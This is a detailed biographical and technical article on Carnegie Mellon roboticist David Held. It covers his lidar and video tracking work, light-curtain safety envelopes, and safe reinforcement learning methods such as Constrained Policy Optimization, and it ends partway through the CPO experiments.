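# David Held of Carnegie Mellon: career and research in robot perception and learning

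## Education, posts, lab and collaborators

David Held is an associate professor in Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute in Pittsburgh, where he directs the Robots Perceiving And Doing (R-PAD) laboratory. His research combines two parts of robotics that engineers have often built separately: perception, which turns camera and laser scanner data into knowledge of what is where, and control, which determines how the robot moves. He worked first on self-driving cars and later mostly on robot arms that handle everyday objects. In between, he co-wrote Constrained Policy Optimization, a 2017 method for training a machine by trial and error under safety limits. He is not the political theorist David Held (1951–2019), who wrote on global governance.

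### From mechanical engineering to robot learning

Held trained as a mechanical engineer and earned his bachelor's degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 2001 and 2005. According to his CV, he designed an outdoor testbed of twelve miniature hovercraft at Caltech in 2003, analyzed magnetometer signals for drone control at MIT in 2004, and ran social psychology experiments at Harvard in 2005. He returned to MIT for a master's degree (2006–07). His thesis was on vibrotactile displays, which convey information through vibrations on the skin. He modeled how the display's small vibrating elements, or tactors, interact with the skin beneath them.

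Held then worked at Evolven Software (2008–09), where he wrote enterprise software for configuration management. At the Weizmann Institute in Israel (2009–10), he developed ways to analyze the stiffness of a simulated octopus arm, which has no fixed joints and can bend anywhere along its length. In 2012, Held, Y. Yekutieli and T. Flash published a conference paper on the stiffness of flexible arms.

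By then he was at Stanford, where he had joined the autonomous driving team in 2010. His master's thesis (2012) was about detecting and tracking cars and detecting street signs, and Stanford's computer science department named it the best master's thesis of the year. Held lists his thesis advisers as Sebastian Thrun, the roboticist who led Google's self-driving car project, and the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt. He stayed for a doctorate (2012–16) and in 2013 interned on Google's self-driving car team, again working on perception.

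Held names Thrun and Silvio Savarese, a computer vision researcher, as his doctoral advisers. Stanford's library lists Savarese as primary adviser for his thesis, *Deep learning and probabilistic methods for robotic perception from streaming data* (2016), and also names Thrun and the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng. Ng's role seems to have been smaller, since Thrun and Savarese together co-wrote five of the papers on Held's CV and Ng co-wrote none. Held argues in the thesis that robots see more reliably when their software models why an object's appearance changes over time.

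Held then spent a year (2016–17) as a postdoctoral researcher in the Robot Learning Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, under Pieter Abbeel. There he shifted from perception to algorithms that let robots learn to manipulate objects. Five papers he wrote with Abbeel appeared at conferences in 2017, including Constrained Policy Optimization and another paper on safety, about moving a policy to a new setting without undue risk.

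Carnegie Mellon hired Held as an assistant professor in 2017 and promoted him to associate professor in 2023. The biography for his June 2026 seminar at the University of Toronto lists that title, as did the CMU Robotics Institute's *Faculty* page in late July 2026.

### The R-PAD lab and its vocabulary

R-PAD's stated aim is to move robots from controlled settings such as factories into cluttered everyday environments. The CMU Robotics Institute's *Robots Perceiving and Doing Lab* page says the lab's main approach is to design machine learning algorithms that understand change in the environment, both how objects can move and how a robot can affect them to complete a task. The work on how objects move continues Held's doctoral thesis, which described it in nearly the same words, and he took up the work on how robots affect objects at Berkeley. His faculty profile lists homes, assisted living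 facilities, schools, hospitals and disaster areas as places where he has in mind for robots to work.

In the lab's papers, a *policy* is the rule that turns what a robot observes into its next action. In current work it is usually a neural network that takes a camera image or depth measurement and outputs a small movement of the gripper. The robot moves, observes again, and repeats the cycle until the task ends. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rule by adjusting the numbers inside the network until it outputs good actions.

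*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error. A designer specifies a reward, a number that rises as the task goes well. For a robot that helps a person into a jacket, the reward might be how far the sleeve has traveled up the arm. As the robot tries different actions, training makes those that led to more reward over the whole attempt more likely next time. This takes many attempts. In *Generalizable Dexterity with Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis from the lab, Zhou points out that collecting data on robots is expensive and slow, and proposes a variant that learns from a fixed set of recordings without new trials.

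*Imitation learning* does not use a reward. A person or a planning program performs the task many times while a computer records what the robot observed and did at each step. The network then learns to produce the recorded action for each observation. This greatly reduces trial and error, but the policy is trained only on situations in the demonstrations. A small error can put the robot in a situation the demonstrations didn't cover, where its next action may be even worse.

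The observation is very often a *point cloud*, a set of 3D points that a laser scanner (lidar) or depth camera measures on the surfaces of a scene. Unlike a photograph, which gives only colors and outlines, a point cloud gives actual distances and changes little if someone repaints the object. It also has many gaps, because the sensor reaches only the surfaces that face it, a folded cloth hides most of itself, and transparent or shiny objects can ruin the depth reading.

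Because attempts on a physical robot take time and can break things, researchers often train a policy in simulation and then run it on a real machine, a process called *sim-to-real transfer*. It works only as well as the simulator matches the world, and color images are hard to match. In SplatSim, a 2025 conference paper on the RPAD Lab's publication list, M. Nomaan Qureshi and colleagues, including Held, replaced the simulator's usual surface models with Gaussian splats, small blurred blobs of color that together form a nearly photographic image of a scene. Policies trained only on these synthetic images succeeded on a real robot in 86.25% of trials on average, against 97.5% for policies trained on real data. That gap of about eleven points is small for this kind of transfer, but it would still matter to anyone relying on the robot.

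### Themes, money and faculty partners

In its early years, Held's lab worked on both driving and manipulation, with grants for each. Argo AI, a self-driving car company, funded a research center at Carnegie Mellon, and Held's share of that money had reached about $1.4 million by the time of his 2022 CV. LG Electronics gave $921,373 for work on deformable objects, which change shape when a robot handles them, and Meta gave three grants of $150,000 for research on grasping and dexterity. For safety research, the lab received $500,000 from the National Science Foundation (NSF) for reinforcement learning that takes account of its own uncertainty, and a $560,502 share of a project on assured autonomy from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

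Held's research has since shifted from driving toward manipulation. All six of the 2025 conference papers on his most recent CV concern manipulation. In his 2026 seminar for Toronto, *Precise and Generalizable Robot Manipulation*, he argued for hierarchical policies, in which one part picks the next sub-goal and another moves the gripper there. He still published on driving in 2024, working with Henny Admoni, a colleague at the Robotics Institute, on which road users matter most to a driver's decisions and on what a driver's gaze reveals about awareness of the traffic.

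Held has repeatedly written papers with four other Carnegie Mellon faculty members, each on a particular subject. Zackory Erickson, an assistant professor at the Robotics Institute, is the most frequent co-author of the four, with thirteen papers on Held's CV. Their best-defined joint project is a robot that dresses people who have limited mobility, a task that involves cloth, contact forces and a moving human arm. In a 2025 study, they and their students ran 264 dressing trials with twelve participants.

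Held and Deva Ramanan have worked together on lidar for driving. They have studied how to divide a point cloud into separate objects, how to use the fact that the space between the sensor and a measured point must be empty, and how to forecast which space will be free a moment later. With Srinivasa Narasimhan, Held has worked on the light curtain, a depth sensor that measures only along a surface the user selects. It is cheaper and gives finer detail than an ordinary lidar, which scans everything in a fixed pattern, but it needs a way to choose where to measure, and their joint papers are about how to choose well. Martial Hebert, now dean of the School of Computer Science, co-wrote papers with Held on estimating an object's pose (its position and orientation) and on filling in the missing parts of point clouds.

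### Students and postdoctoral researchers

In 2022 Held listed one postdoctoral researcher, seven doctoral students, nine master's students and one undergraduate as current members of his group. Most of those doctoral students have since graduated.

Xingyu Lin worked with Held from 2017 to 2022. Lin's thesis, *Learning Structured World Model for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2022), introduced a benchmark for handling fluids, cloth and rope, and then methods that predict how such materials will move so that a robot can plan ahead. Lin then joined Abbeel's group at Berkeley, where Held had been a postdoc six years earlier. OpenAI hired Lin as a member of technical staff in August 2024, according to Lin's CV (2025).

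Siddharth Ancha completed a doctorate on the control of light curtains in the Machine Learning Department in 2022, with Held and Narasimhan as joint advisers. Ancha then did a postdoc at MIT with Nicholas Roy. Ancha's personal page says that Ancha is now a research scientist there and has moved toward manipulation.

Brian Okorn defended his thesis, *Object Pose Estimation without Direct Supervision*, in August 2022. It addresses how to train pose estimators without labeled poses. Held and Hebert co-chaired the committee, and the defense notice lists Savarese, Held's doctoral adviser, among the other members.

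Wenxuan Zhou, whose page names Held as adviser, finished in October 2023. Besides the work on recorded data, Zhou studied how a robot with a simple gripper can use its surroundings to do tasks the gripper cannot do alone.

Held chaired the thesis committee of Thomas Weng, who wrote on objects that are hard to see or model, such as glassware and cloth. In the thesis described in the CMU Robotics Institute's notice *Redefining the Perception-Action Interface*, Weng proposed that a perception system should report where and how to touch an object, instead of the usual labels and bounding boxes. Held also chaired the committee of Benjamin Eisner, who defended in April 2025. *Deep 3D Geometric Reasoning for Robot Manipulation* (Eisner, 2025) is about how a robot can infer from an object's 3D shape what it can do with the object.

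Yufei Wang, co-advised by Erickson, is seventh on Held's 2022 list. Wang was previously a master's student in the group and is first or joint first author of much of its recent work on dressing and on opening doors and drawers.

Daniel Seita worked on deformable objects as a postdoctoral researcher under Held from September 2021 to July 2023, then became an assistant professor at the University of Southern California (Seita, 2024).

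Carl Qi, a master's student whom Lin mentored at Carnegie Mellon, left for a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin and was later second author of a paper that Held's group published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. The paper describes software that discovers the objects in a video without human labels and predicts their motion. It was among the 1.18% of submissions that the organizers picked for a talk. Aviv Tamar, another co-author, also wrote Constrained Policy Optimization with Held nine years earlier.

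### Awards and service

Held's largest individual award is a CAREER grant, which the NSF gives to faculty members early in their careers. The $597,151 grant was awarded in 2021 and ran until February 2026. It funded a project titled "Self-supervised Representation Learning for Deformable Object Manipulation." A representation is a compact numerical description of an object's state. Six numbers are enough for a rigid mug, three for position and three for orientation. A crumpled shirt can't be described so simply, so the project aimed to have robots learn a representation from their own data, without human labels. In *CAREER*, a poster on the project, Held (2023) asked how a robot that has seen demonstrations of single skills, such as cutting, pushing and spreading, could combine them in sequence to complete a longer task.

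He also received a Google Faculty Research Award in 2017. This is probably the $50,000 gift that his 2022 CV dates to February 2018, for teaching a computer to pick out an object in an image after a single example.

His papers have come close to the top prize at several conferences without taking it:

| Year | Conference | Paper's subject | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | International Conference on Robotics and Automation | Tracking with lidar and color images | Best vision paper finalist |
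| 2018 | International Conference on 3D Vision | Completing partial point clouds | Best paper honorable mention |
| 2021 | Conference on Robot Learning | Combining planning with reinforcement learning | Best paper finalist |
| 2022 | Robotics: Science and Systems | Opening doors, drawers and other jointed objects | Best paper finalist |

From 2022 to 2025, Held co-chaired the robot learning technical committee of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, the field's main professional body. He was publications chair of the Conference on Robot Learning in 2024 and helped organize a workshop on deformable objects at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation each year from 2022 to 2025. At Carnegie Mellon, he founded the AI Mentor-Matching Program in 2017, his first year on the faculty, and remains its faculty sponsor.

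## Tracking moving objects for self-driving cars

Before a self-driving car changes lanes, it needs to measure how fast the vehicles around it are moving, and at an intersection it should detect when another car starts to creep forward. The Stanford car used lidar and a camera for this. In an interview for TechTarget's *New deep learning algorithms could improve robot sight*, Held explained that the lidar measures distance by timing how long each beam takes to return, while the camera records the same surroundings. The lidar turned ten times a second and measured about 100,000 points per turn. Those points thin out with distance, so a distant car might get only a few dozen. The camera images were far denser but contained no distances.

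Neither sensor measured velocity, so software had to estimate it from how far an object moved between two scans taken a tenth of a second apart. At that interval, an error of 10 cm in position becomes an error of 1 m/s in speed. Many trackers followed an object's centroid, the center of its visible points. But as a car with lidar drives past another car, the lidar reaches different parts of the other car's surface, which shifts the centroid. The centroid of a parked car can appear to move by as much as 3 m.

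The shifting centroid is one example of the changes in appearance that Held set out to model in his doctoral thesis. Occlusion (one object hiding another) and poor lighting cause others. Software with a model of how appearance normally changes from one moment to the next can discount changes that do not come from the object's own motion. Held applied this idea to dividing a scene into objects, tracking them, estimating their velocity and recognizing what they are.

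### The 2013 tracker and its parked-car test

In *Precision Tracking with Sparse 3D and Dense Color 2D Data* (2013), Held, Levinson and Thrun combined laser and camera data. Their program lays the laser points over the camera image and estimates a 3D position for each pixel on the target car from the four laser points around it. It drops pixels that may belong to something in front of the car, such as a pole, leaving a dense, colored point cloud.

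The program then slides the new cloud over the previous one to find the best fit. It starts with a grid of possible shifts 10 cm apart, and a quick check on a thinned-out cloud often cuts their number by a factor of ten or a hundred. It scores each remaining shift by adding up, for every point, the squared distance to the nearest point in the old cloud and ten times the squared difference in brightness, with a fixed penalty if there is no match nearby. It takes the shift with the lowest score, searches around it in finer steps, allowing for rotation, and divides the result by the time between scans to get the object's velocity.

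Velocity estimates were hard to check. Earlier researchers had put measuring equipment on a single target car or labeled a few tracks by hand. Held and colleagues used parked cars. Seen from a moving car, a parked car appears to move backward at the observer's own speed, which the observer's navigation system records. When the observer turns, the parked car also appears to swing around it, and a short calculation accounts for that. The researchers therefore knew the correct relative velocity of every parked car on the route. They passed 558 parked cars in a drive of six and a half minutes, and kept 466 after excluding cars that the software had merged with a neighbor or a lamppost and tracks washed out by lens flare.

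The mean absolute error was 0.27 m/s, or about 1 km/h, and the root-mean-square (RMS) error, which gives more weight to large errors, was 0.47 m/s. The abstract gives these figures for all 466 cars, but they apply only to frames with at least 50 laser points on the target. Those frames make up about three quarters of the total and come from 465 cars. The table shows how much the errors grow when the sparser frames are included. It also covers iterative closest point (ICP), a standard method that starts from a guess and improves the fit step by step.

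| Method (errors in m/s) | Mean, 50+ points | RMS, 50+ points | Mean, all frames | RMS, all frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Full method without added pixels | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Full method without color | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 1.05 |
| ICP with color | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| ICP without color | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Centroid only | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.27 |

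On the denser frames, ICP with color has a slightly lower mean error than the full method but a higher RMS error. It is usually very accurate but occasionally makes large errors, because it converges to the nearest good fit even when a better one lies farther away. For a car in traffic, these occasional large errors are more serious than a slightly higher mean error.

The full method was too slow for driving. The lidar delivers a new frame every tenth of a second, but the method took about half a second per frame according to one passage in the paper and 2.9 seconds according to another. Without the added pixels, it took 86 milliseconds and lost little accuracy.

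Parked cars also differ from traffic in that the shadows on them and the background behind them change less, which makes tracking easier, but cars in a row hide one another more. For moving cars, the only evidence of the tracker's accuracy was that the 3D models it built from successive scans looked recognizable.

### Searching from coarse to fine

Even 86 milliseconds is too long when a car must track many objects at once. The 2013 method also ignored how an object had been moving a moment earlier. The group, with Savarese as a fourth author, addressed both problems in a new tracker. *Robust Real-Time Tracking Combining 3D Shape, Color, and Motion* (Held, Levinson and colleagues, 2015) describes it in full.

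The tracker gives every candidate velocity a probability, which depends partly on how well the two scans fit together. To measure the fit, it moves the points from the earlier scan to where the candidate velocity would put them and pairs each new point with the nearest moved one. In simplified form, the score for a pair is exp(−*d*²/2*σ*²) + *k*, where *d* is the distance between the points and *σ* reflects the sensor's noise and the spacing of its beams. The tracker multiplies the scores of all the pairs. The constant *k* keeps one point with no close partner from pushing the whole product almost to zero, since such a point may lie on a surface that has just come out from behind another car.

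The probability also depends on past motion. The tracker assumes that an object will roughly keep its previous velocity, so a candidate that implies violent braking gets a low probability. If camera images are available, the probability also depends on color. The researchers measured how much a surface's color normally changes between frames by comparing matching points as their car drove past. The color model also allows for the chance that lens flare changes every color in the image at once.

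Computing all this for every velocity on a fine grid would take too long. The researchers' method, *annealed dynamic histograms*, starts with a coarse grid of cells, each covering a range of possible movements 1 m wide. The tracker computes a probability for each cell and splits every cell above one in ten thousand into nine smaller ones, three along each horizontal direction. Repeated splitting reduces the width to 33 cm, 11 cm and finally about 4 cm. The tracker leaves improbable cells whole because splitting them would gain little. Dividing a cell of probability *P* into *n* parts changes the overall distribution by at most *P* ln *n* in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

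A coarse search could easily discard the right answer, because the center of a 1 m cell may be half a meter from the true movement, and at that distance even a correct match looks poor. The tracker therefore widens the tolerance *σ* in proportion to the cell size, so the tolerance tightens as the cells shrink. This gradual tightening is called "annealing," a term borrowed from the slow cooling of metal.

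When a cell splits, the new cells divide its probability among them, and all other cells keep theirs. So after every round the tracker has a complete set of probabilities that add up to one. The car's planning software can stop the tracker early and use a rough estimate, or let it run longer for a finer one.

Held and colleagues tested the tracker on 515 parked cars. Tracking the centroid with a Kalman filter, a standard smoothing method, took 0.004 milliseconds per object but had an RMS error of 0.78 m/s. The best version of ICP had an error of 0.63 m/s. The new tracker's error was 0.53 m/s when it ran in 0.37 milliseconds and 0.49 m/s when it ran in 0.64 milliseconds. Adding color reduced the error to 0.43 m/s. Searching the whole fine grid was about 138 times slower and roughly as accurate. A two-level search that E. B. Olson published in 2009 also had an error of 0.49 m/s, but it tested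 3,899 candidates on average, compared with 172 for the new tracker.

The tracker's error fell only slightly, from 0.47 m/s in the 2013 version to 0.43 m/s, but the newer test was harder. It included frames with few laser points, for which the closest earlier figure is 0.86 m/s, and images with lens flare, which the first test left out. The new tracker also improved between its two publications. *Combining 3D Shape, Color, and Motion for Robust Anytime Tracking* (Held, Levinson and colleagues, 2014) presented a version that needed at least 0.7 milliseconds and beat similarly fast methods by at least 10%. A year later the margin was 25%. Much of the improvement came from always fitting the smaller of the two point clouds to the larger, so that newly visible points no longer distorted the fit.

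The RMS error rose with distance, from 0.15 m/s for cars within 5 m to 1.4 m/s for cars 65 m away, where the gaps between laser points are wide. A Bosch radar of the time could measure speed to within 0.12 m/s, but only along the line between the sensor and the object, and a car crossing an intersection moves mostly across that line.

The researchers did not know the true speeds of people, bicycles and moving cars, so they judged the tracking by stacking each object's scans into a 3D model and scoring the model's sharpness from 0 to 1. The new tracker beat the centroid filter by 0.42 to 0.38 for people, 0.38 to 0.31 for bicycles and 0.33 to 0.27 for cars, a clear lead but a smaller one than on parked cars. The tracker relied on other software to decide which points belonged to which object, and the parked-car test left out the 7% of tracks in which that software had merged separate objects.

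### GOTURN

In *Learning to Track at 100 FPS with Deep Regression Networks*, Held, Thrun and Savarese (2016) turned to ordinary video and replaced the hand-built probability model with a neural network. A user marks an object in the first frame, and their tracker, GOTURN (Generic Object Tracking Using Regression Networks), draws a box around it in every later frame. Unlike the lidar trackers, GOTURN gives only the object's position in the image, not its distance or speed in meters.

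The network receives two crops. The first comes from the previous frame and shows which object to follow. It is centered on the object and is twice as wide and high as the object's box. The second covers the same area of the current frame, where the object should still be if it has not moved too far. A stack of image-processing layers turns each crop into a list of features. Three further layers compare the lists and output the coordinates of two opposite corners of the new box.

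Most neural-network trackers of the time learned to tell the marked object from its background while tracking it, and many scored a large number of image patches in each frame to find it. This limited them to between 0.8 and 15 frames per second, and the most accurate ran at about 1. GOTURN did all its training beforehand and left the network unchanged during tracking, so each new frame needed only one pass through it. It ran at 100 frames per second on one graphics card and 165 on a newer one, but at only 2.7 on an ordinary processor.

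The researchers trained the tracker on 307 short videos and about 135,000 still images in which people had marked objects with boxes. They cut two slightly different crops from a still image and treated them as successive frames. They chose small shifts more often than large ones, because real objects tend to move smoothly, and this reduced the overall error by 20%. Penalizing the absolute error of the box coordinates during training, instead of the squared error, helped even more, cutting the overall tracking error from 0.43 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Squared error barely penalized small mistakes, so over a long video the box could shrink to a point or grow to fill the image.

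GOTURN ranked first overall against 38 other trackers on the 25 videos of the 2014 Visual Object Tracking challenge, a standard benchmark. That competition was two years old by then, but Held and colleagues could not use the 2015 edition because too many of its videos overlapped with their training set.

Held and colleagues reported that GOTURN could fail when something hid the object, or because the network had fitted too closely to the objects in its training videos. It could also lose an object that moved fast enough to leave the search area. *Deep-LK for Efficient Adaptive Object Tracking* (2017) criticized GOTURN for doing poorly on unfamiliar objects and partly blamed the frozen network, which also made it fast. Held and colleagues had found that GOTURN performed well on new kinds of object, but their appendix partly supports the criticism, since extra training videos made the tracker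 much less likely to lose familiar kinds of object and helped far less with unfamiliar ones.

GOTURN is now mainly of historical interest. It relies only on the previous frame, so after an object disappears behind something, it has no earlier image of the object to use. Leading trackers in 2025–26 store information from several earlier frames and often outline the object pixel by pixel. Meta's SAM 3, released in November 2025, can also take a short phrase and track everything in the video that matches it.

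### Learning motion without labels

GOTURN's training depended on hand-drawn boxes. At Carnegie Mellon, Held returned to lidar and looked for ways to train without such labels. In *Just Go with the Flow* (2019), Mittal, Okorn and Held worked on *scene flow*, the 3D movement of every point between one scan and the next. Scene flow does not require detecting whole objects first, so a detection error cannot spoil the result. But labeling the motion of every point by hand is very expensive.

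Their method gets its training signal from the scans themselves. The network predicts where each point will move, and training penalizes the distance from that predicted position to the nearest point in the next scan. The network could avoid this penalty by sending every point to the same point in the next scan. So it must also predict the motion back, and training penalizes any point that doesn't return to where it started. Predicting no motion at all would avoid this second penalty but not the first.

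In practice, errors in the forward prediction distorted the point cloud and made the reverse prediction unreliable. The researchers therefore started the reverse prediction halfway between each predicted point and its nearest real neighbor, a step they call anchoring.

| Training after a start on synthetic scenes | Average error (m) | Points within 5 cm or 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.122 | 25.4% |
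| Labeled real scans | 0.100 | 31.4% |
| Unlabeled real scans | 0.105 | 46.5% |
| Unlabeled, then labeled real scans | 0.091 | 47.9% |

Training on unlabeled data roughly matched training with labels on average error and produced a much larger share of accurate points. The method still relied on some labels, because every version began with synthetic scenes in which a computer supplied the correct motion. It also needed a lot of data. When the researchers added only the small KITTI driving dataset, without its labels, the average error was 0.126 m, no better than with synthetic scenes alone.

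With only unlabeled data, the return trip helped little. The nearest-point penalty alone gave an error of 0.108 m. Adding the return trip without anchoring raised the error to 0.146 m; with anchoring, it was 0.107 m. The return trip's benefit was clearer when labeled training followed.

### Light curtains and safety envelopes

The light curtain, the steerable depth sensor that Held studied with Narasimhan and Ancha, sweeps a thin vertical sheet of laser light across the scene. A camera reads out its image one column at a time, in step with the sweep. An object shows up brightly only where the sheet crosses the line of sight of the active column. The user chooses one distance for each column by steering the mirror that directs the laser, and together these distances form the curtain.

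In *Active Safety Envelopes using Light Curtains with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2021), Ancha, Pathak and colleagues used the sensor to find a *safety envelope*, an imaginary surface just in front of the nearest obstacle in every direction. The space between the robot and the envelope is free to drive in. Once the system has found part of the envelope, a neural network predicts where it will be a moment later, and the system places the next curtain there. But a network that follows known obstacles can miss a pedestrian who has just stepped into view, so the system also places curtains at random. If one of them detects something, that measurement overrides the prediction.

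For random curtains, Ancha and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of detecting an object. The mirror can turn and accelerate only so fast, so the curtain's distance in one column limits its distance in the next. The program starts at the last column and works backward. If a curtain at a given distance would hit the object, the probability of detection is 1. If not, it is the average of the probabilities at the distances the curtain could move to next, weighted by how likely each move is. For an object 2 m by 2 m, this took about 0.8 seconds. Generating random curtains and counting the hits was orders of magnitude slower and gave only an estimate.

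If one curtain detects an object with probability *p*, then *n* independent curtains detect it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Four curtains, which take about 67 milliseconds, had at least a 90% chance of detecting an average-sized object of any class in KITTI. The formula implies that a single curtain detects such an object at least 44% of the time.

The guarantee is narrower than the term "safety envelope" may suggest. It gives the probability, computed with a simulation of the sensor, that random curtains will detect an object of a specified shape, size and position. It does not cover the neural network's predictions or ensure that the vehicle will avoid a collision. With a 90% chance of detection, the object would still be missed one time in ten, although further curtains quickly reduce the chance of a miss if the object stays in view.

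The random curtains also improved the envelope. In simulated city traffic, the full system had about half the error of a simple hand-written rule that moved the curtain back and forth (0.057 against 0.115 on the researchers' main measure). Without random curtains, the network's error was 0.122, slightly worse than the rule's. In a real test with two people walking, the full system's RMS depth error was about a quarter lower than the rule's when they walked quickly, but only 8% lower when they walked slowly.

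According to the RPAD Lab's publication list, Ancha, Held and colleagues published a journal article in 2024 on using light curtains to estimate velocity, the problem Held had started with at Stanford. The lab's research page now lists object tracking under "Previous Directions," where the most recent paper, from 2023, is about tracking cloth.

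## Learning under safety constraints

A robot that learns by trial and error has to try actions before it knows what they will do. A bad attempt does no harm in a simulator, but a physical robot can break itself, the object in its gripper or something nearby, or injure a person. In an example from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a factory arm learning to assemble parts may flail at random at first and could hit someone working beside it.

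Two common precautions only partly solve the problem of keeping robots safe while they learn. Engineers can fence the robot off, but then a robot meant to work among people trains without people around. They can also train it in simulation, but it still has to adapt to the real world, and its behavior can be dangerous while it adapts. Held began working on this problem during his postdoctoral year at Berkeley and has returned to it since.

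### Limiting force while a robot adapts

In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017), Held, McCarthy and colleagues proposed that a robot in a new setting should start with weak movements and use more force only after it has behaved safely. They studied a robot arm that had learned a task in simulation and had to adjust to different conditions. They aimed to maximize reward while keeping the expected damage below a limit *D* after every policy update.

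Their method controls damage through two simpler quantities. The *unsafety rate*, *p*, is the share of time steps in which the robot breaks a rule set by the designer, such as a maximum tilt for a cup it is holding. The torque limit, *T*, is the largest turning force that any joint may apply. The researchers assumed that the robot can cause damage only while breaking the rule, and that the worst possible damage is proportional to the torque limit. In suitable units, expected damage is at most *p* × *T*, so the method has to keep *p* × *T* at or below *D*. The robot may therefore use more force as it breaks the rule less often.

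The method adds two worst-case allowances to *p* before dividing *D* by it to set *T*, because *p* describes the last batch of attempts, and both the policy and the torque limit are about to change. One is the probability that the policy output a torque at or above the old limit, since a new limit would change what the robot does in those cases. The other is an estimate of how much the update will change the policy's choice of actions. The training algorithm caps that change, and with the cap used in the experiments the allowance is about 13 percentage points. The method treats every changed action as unsafe. Suppose *D* is 0.5, the cup tilts too far in 20% of time steps, and the allowances add 20 percentage points. The next torque limit is then 0.5/0.4, or 1.25 newton-meters.

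Held and colleagues tested this on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, which had to swirl a cup in a horizontal circle without tilting it. They trained the policy in one simulation and moved it to another in which masses and damping were 10 to 100 times lower. Expected damage was high in the early rounds with a fixed limit of 3 newton-meters, but stayed below *D* with the adaptive limit, which started at 0.1. Removing either allowance raised expected damage above *D*. In further tests with other values of *D*, damage sometimes exceeded the threshold even with the full method, which the researchers attributed to small batches of attempts.

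Three runs on a real PR2 stayed below the damage limit. The researchers then filled the cup with almonds and let the robot swirl it for just over eight minutes. Over five repeats, the robot spilled an average of 7.8 almonds with the method and 18.2 without torque limits.

The real robot had so much friction that the researchers started its torque limit at 1.8 newton-meters, with *D* at 1.3. This departed from the method's rule that the starting limit should be below *D*, which keeps expected damage within bounds even if the robot is unsafe at every time step. At 1.8, the bound holds only if the robot is unsafe in less than about 72% of time steps.

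The method also requires someone to know in advance which situations are dangerous. It assumes that weaker movements do less damage, but a gentle push can still knock a glass off a table. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017), published the same year, states that the assumptions behind that work "restrict the applicability" of its methods, but does not name the assumptions. Held co-wrote both papers.

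### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) works with any cost a designer can measure and has no torque limit. It applies to a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit. A cost might be 1 for every step in a forbidden area and 0 otherwise. A policy is acceptable if its expected total cost is at most the limit *d*, and the goal is to find the acceptable policy with the highest expected total reward.

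Both totals are discounted, so a reward or cost *t* steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value, where γ is slightly below 1. If the cost never exceeds 1 per step, the total cost can't be more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe step, but it is hard to predict how safe the robot will be with a given penalty. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to take unsafe steps anyway because the reward for the task outweighs it. If it is too large, the robot may learn to do nothing. With a cost limit, the designer sets the level of safety and the algorithm finds the penalty that achieves it.

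Training proceeds in rounds. The robot runs its current policy, and the algorithm uses the results to choose the next one. It has to judge the next policy's cost before the robot has tried that policy. CPO does this with *advantages*. The advantage of an action is how much more total reward the robot can expect if it takes that action once and then returns to its current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. A cost advantage is the same comparison for cost. In each round, CPO looks for a new policy that does the following:

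- It maximizes the average advantage of the actions the new policy would take.
- It keeps the estimated total cost, *J* + *A*/(1 − γ), at or below *d*. Here *J* is the current policy's total cost, and *A* is the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions.
- It keeps the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old policies at or below a small number, δ.

The averages cover the states that the old policy visited. The new policy will visit somewhat different ones, so the estimates are reliable only if the two policies are similar. The update therefore limits the KL divergence between them. This limit comes from trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a 2015 algorithm that has no cost limits.

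Solving this problem exactly would take too long for a neural network with thousands of parameters, so CPO replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one. The resulting problem has only one unknown for each cost limit and one for the divergence limit. CPO then shortens the step, if necessary, until the estimated cost is within the limit. If earlier errors have left the policy so far over the limit that no permitted step can bring it back, CPO ignores the reward for that round and only reduces the cost.

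### What the guarantee allows

Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far the true cost can exceed the limit. If the new policy solves the problem above exactly, then:

cost ≤ *d* + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

The new policy's actions have an average cost advantage in each state, and ε is the largest absolute value of that average across all states. The bound depends on the average divergence between the two policies, which is the quantity TRPO and CPO limit, whereas earlier bounds of this kind depended on the largest divergence in any state.

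The second term is the possible excess over the limit. The table gives its size for δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, when the cost is at most 1 per step.

| γ | Possible excess over the limit | Highest possible total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 140 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 563 | 200 |

The guarantee is useful at γ = 0.9. In the other two rows it rules nothing out, because it allows more cost than the robot could possibly accumulate. The last row uses the γ and δ from the paper's own experiments. An ε of 0.1 is not pessimistic, since at γ = 0.99 a single action could in principle change the total cost by as much as 100. The guarantee gets weaker the further ahead the robot has to look, and the excess grows so fast because 1 − γ is squared.

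The researchers also derived an update that would, in theory, never exceed the limit. But it penalizes every departure from the old policy, and its steps might be very small when γ is close to 1. They therefore chose the faster version and promised only "near-constraint satisfaction." For long tasks, the evidence for CPO comes from experiments.

The limit also applies only to the average cost. A limit of 10 permits a policy whose cost is 0 in nine attempts out of ten and 100 in the tenth. That may be acceptable if the cost measures wear on a gearbox, but not if it measures injuries.

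### The 2017 experiments

The experiments were all in simulation. In a task called Circle, the robot earned reward for running around a wide circle but had to stay in a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it earned 10 points for each apple it collected and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a basic humanoid, and the researchers tested every combination of robot and task except the humanoid in Gather.

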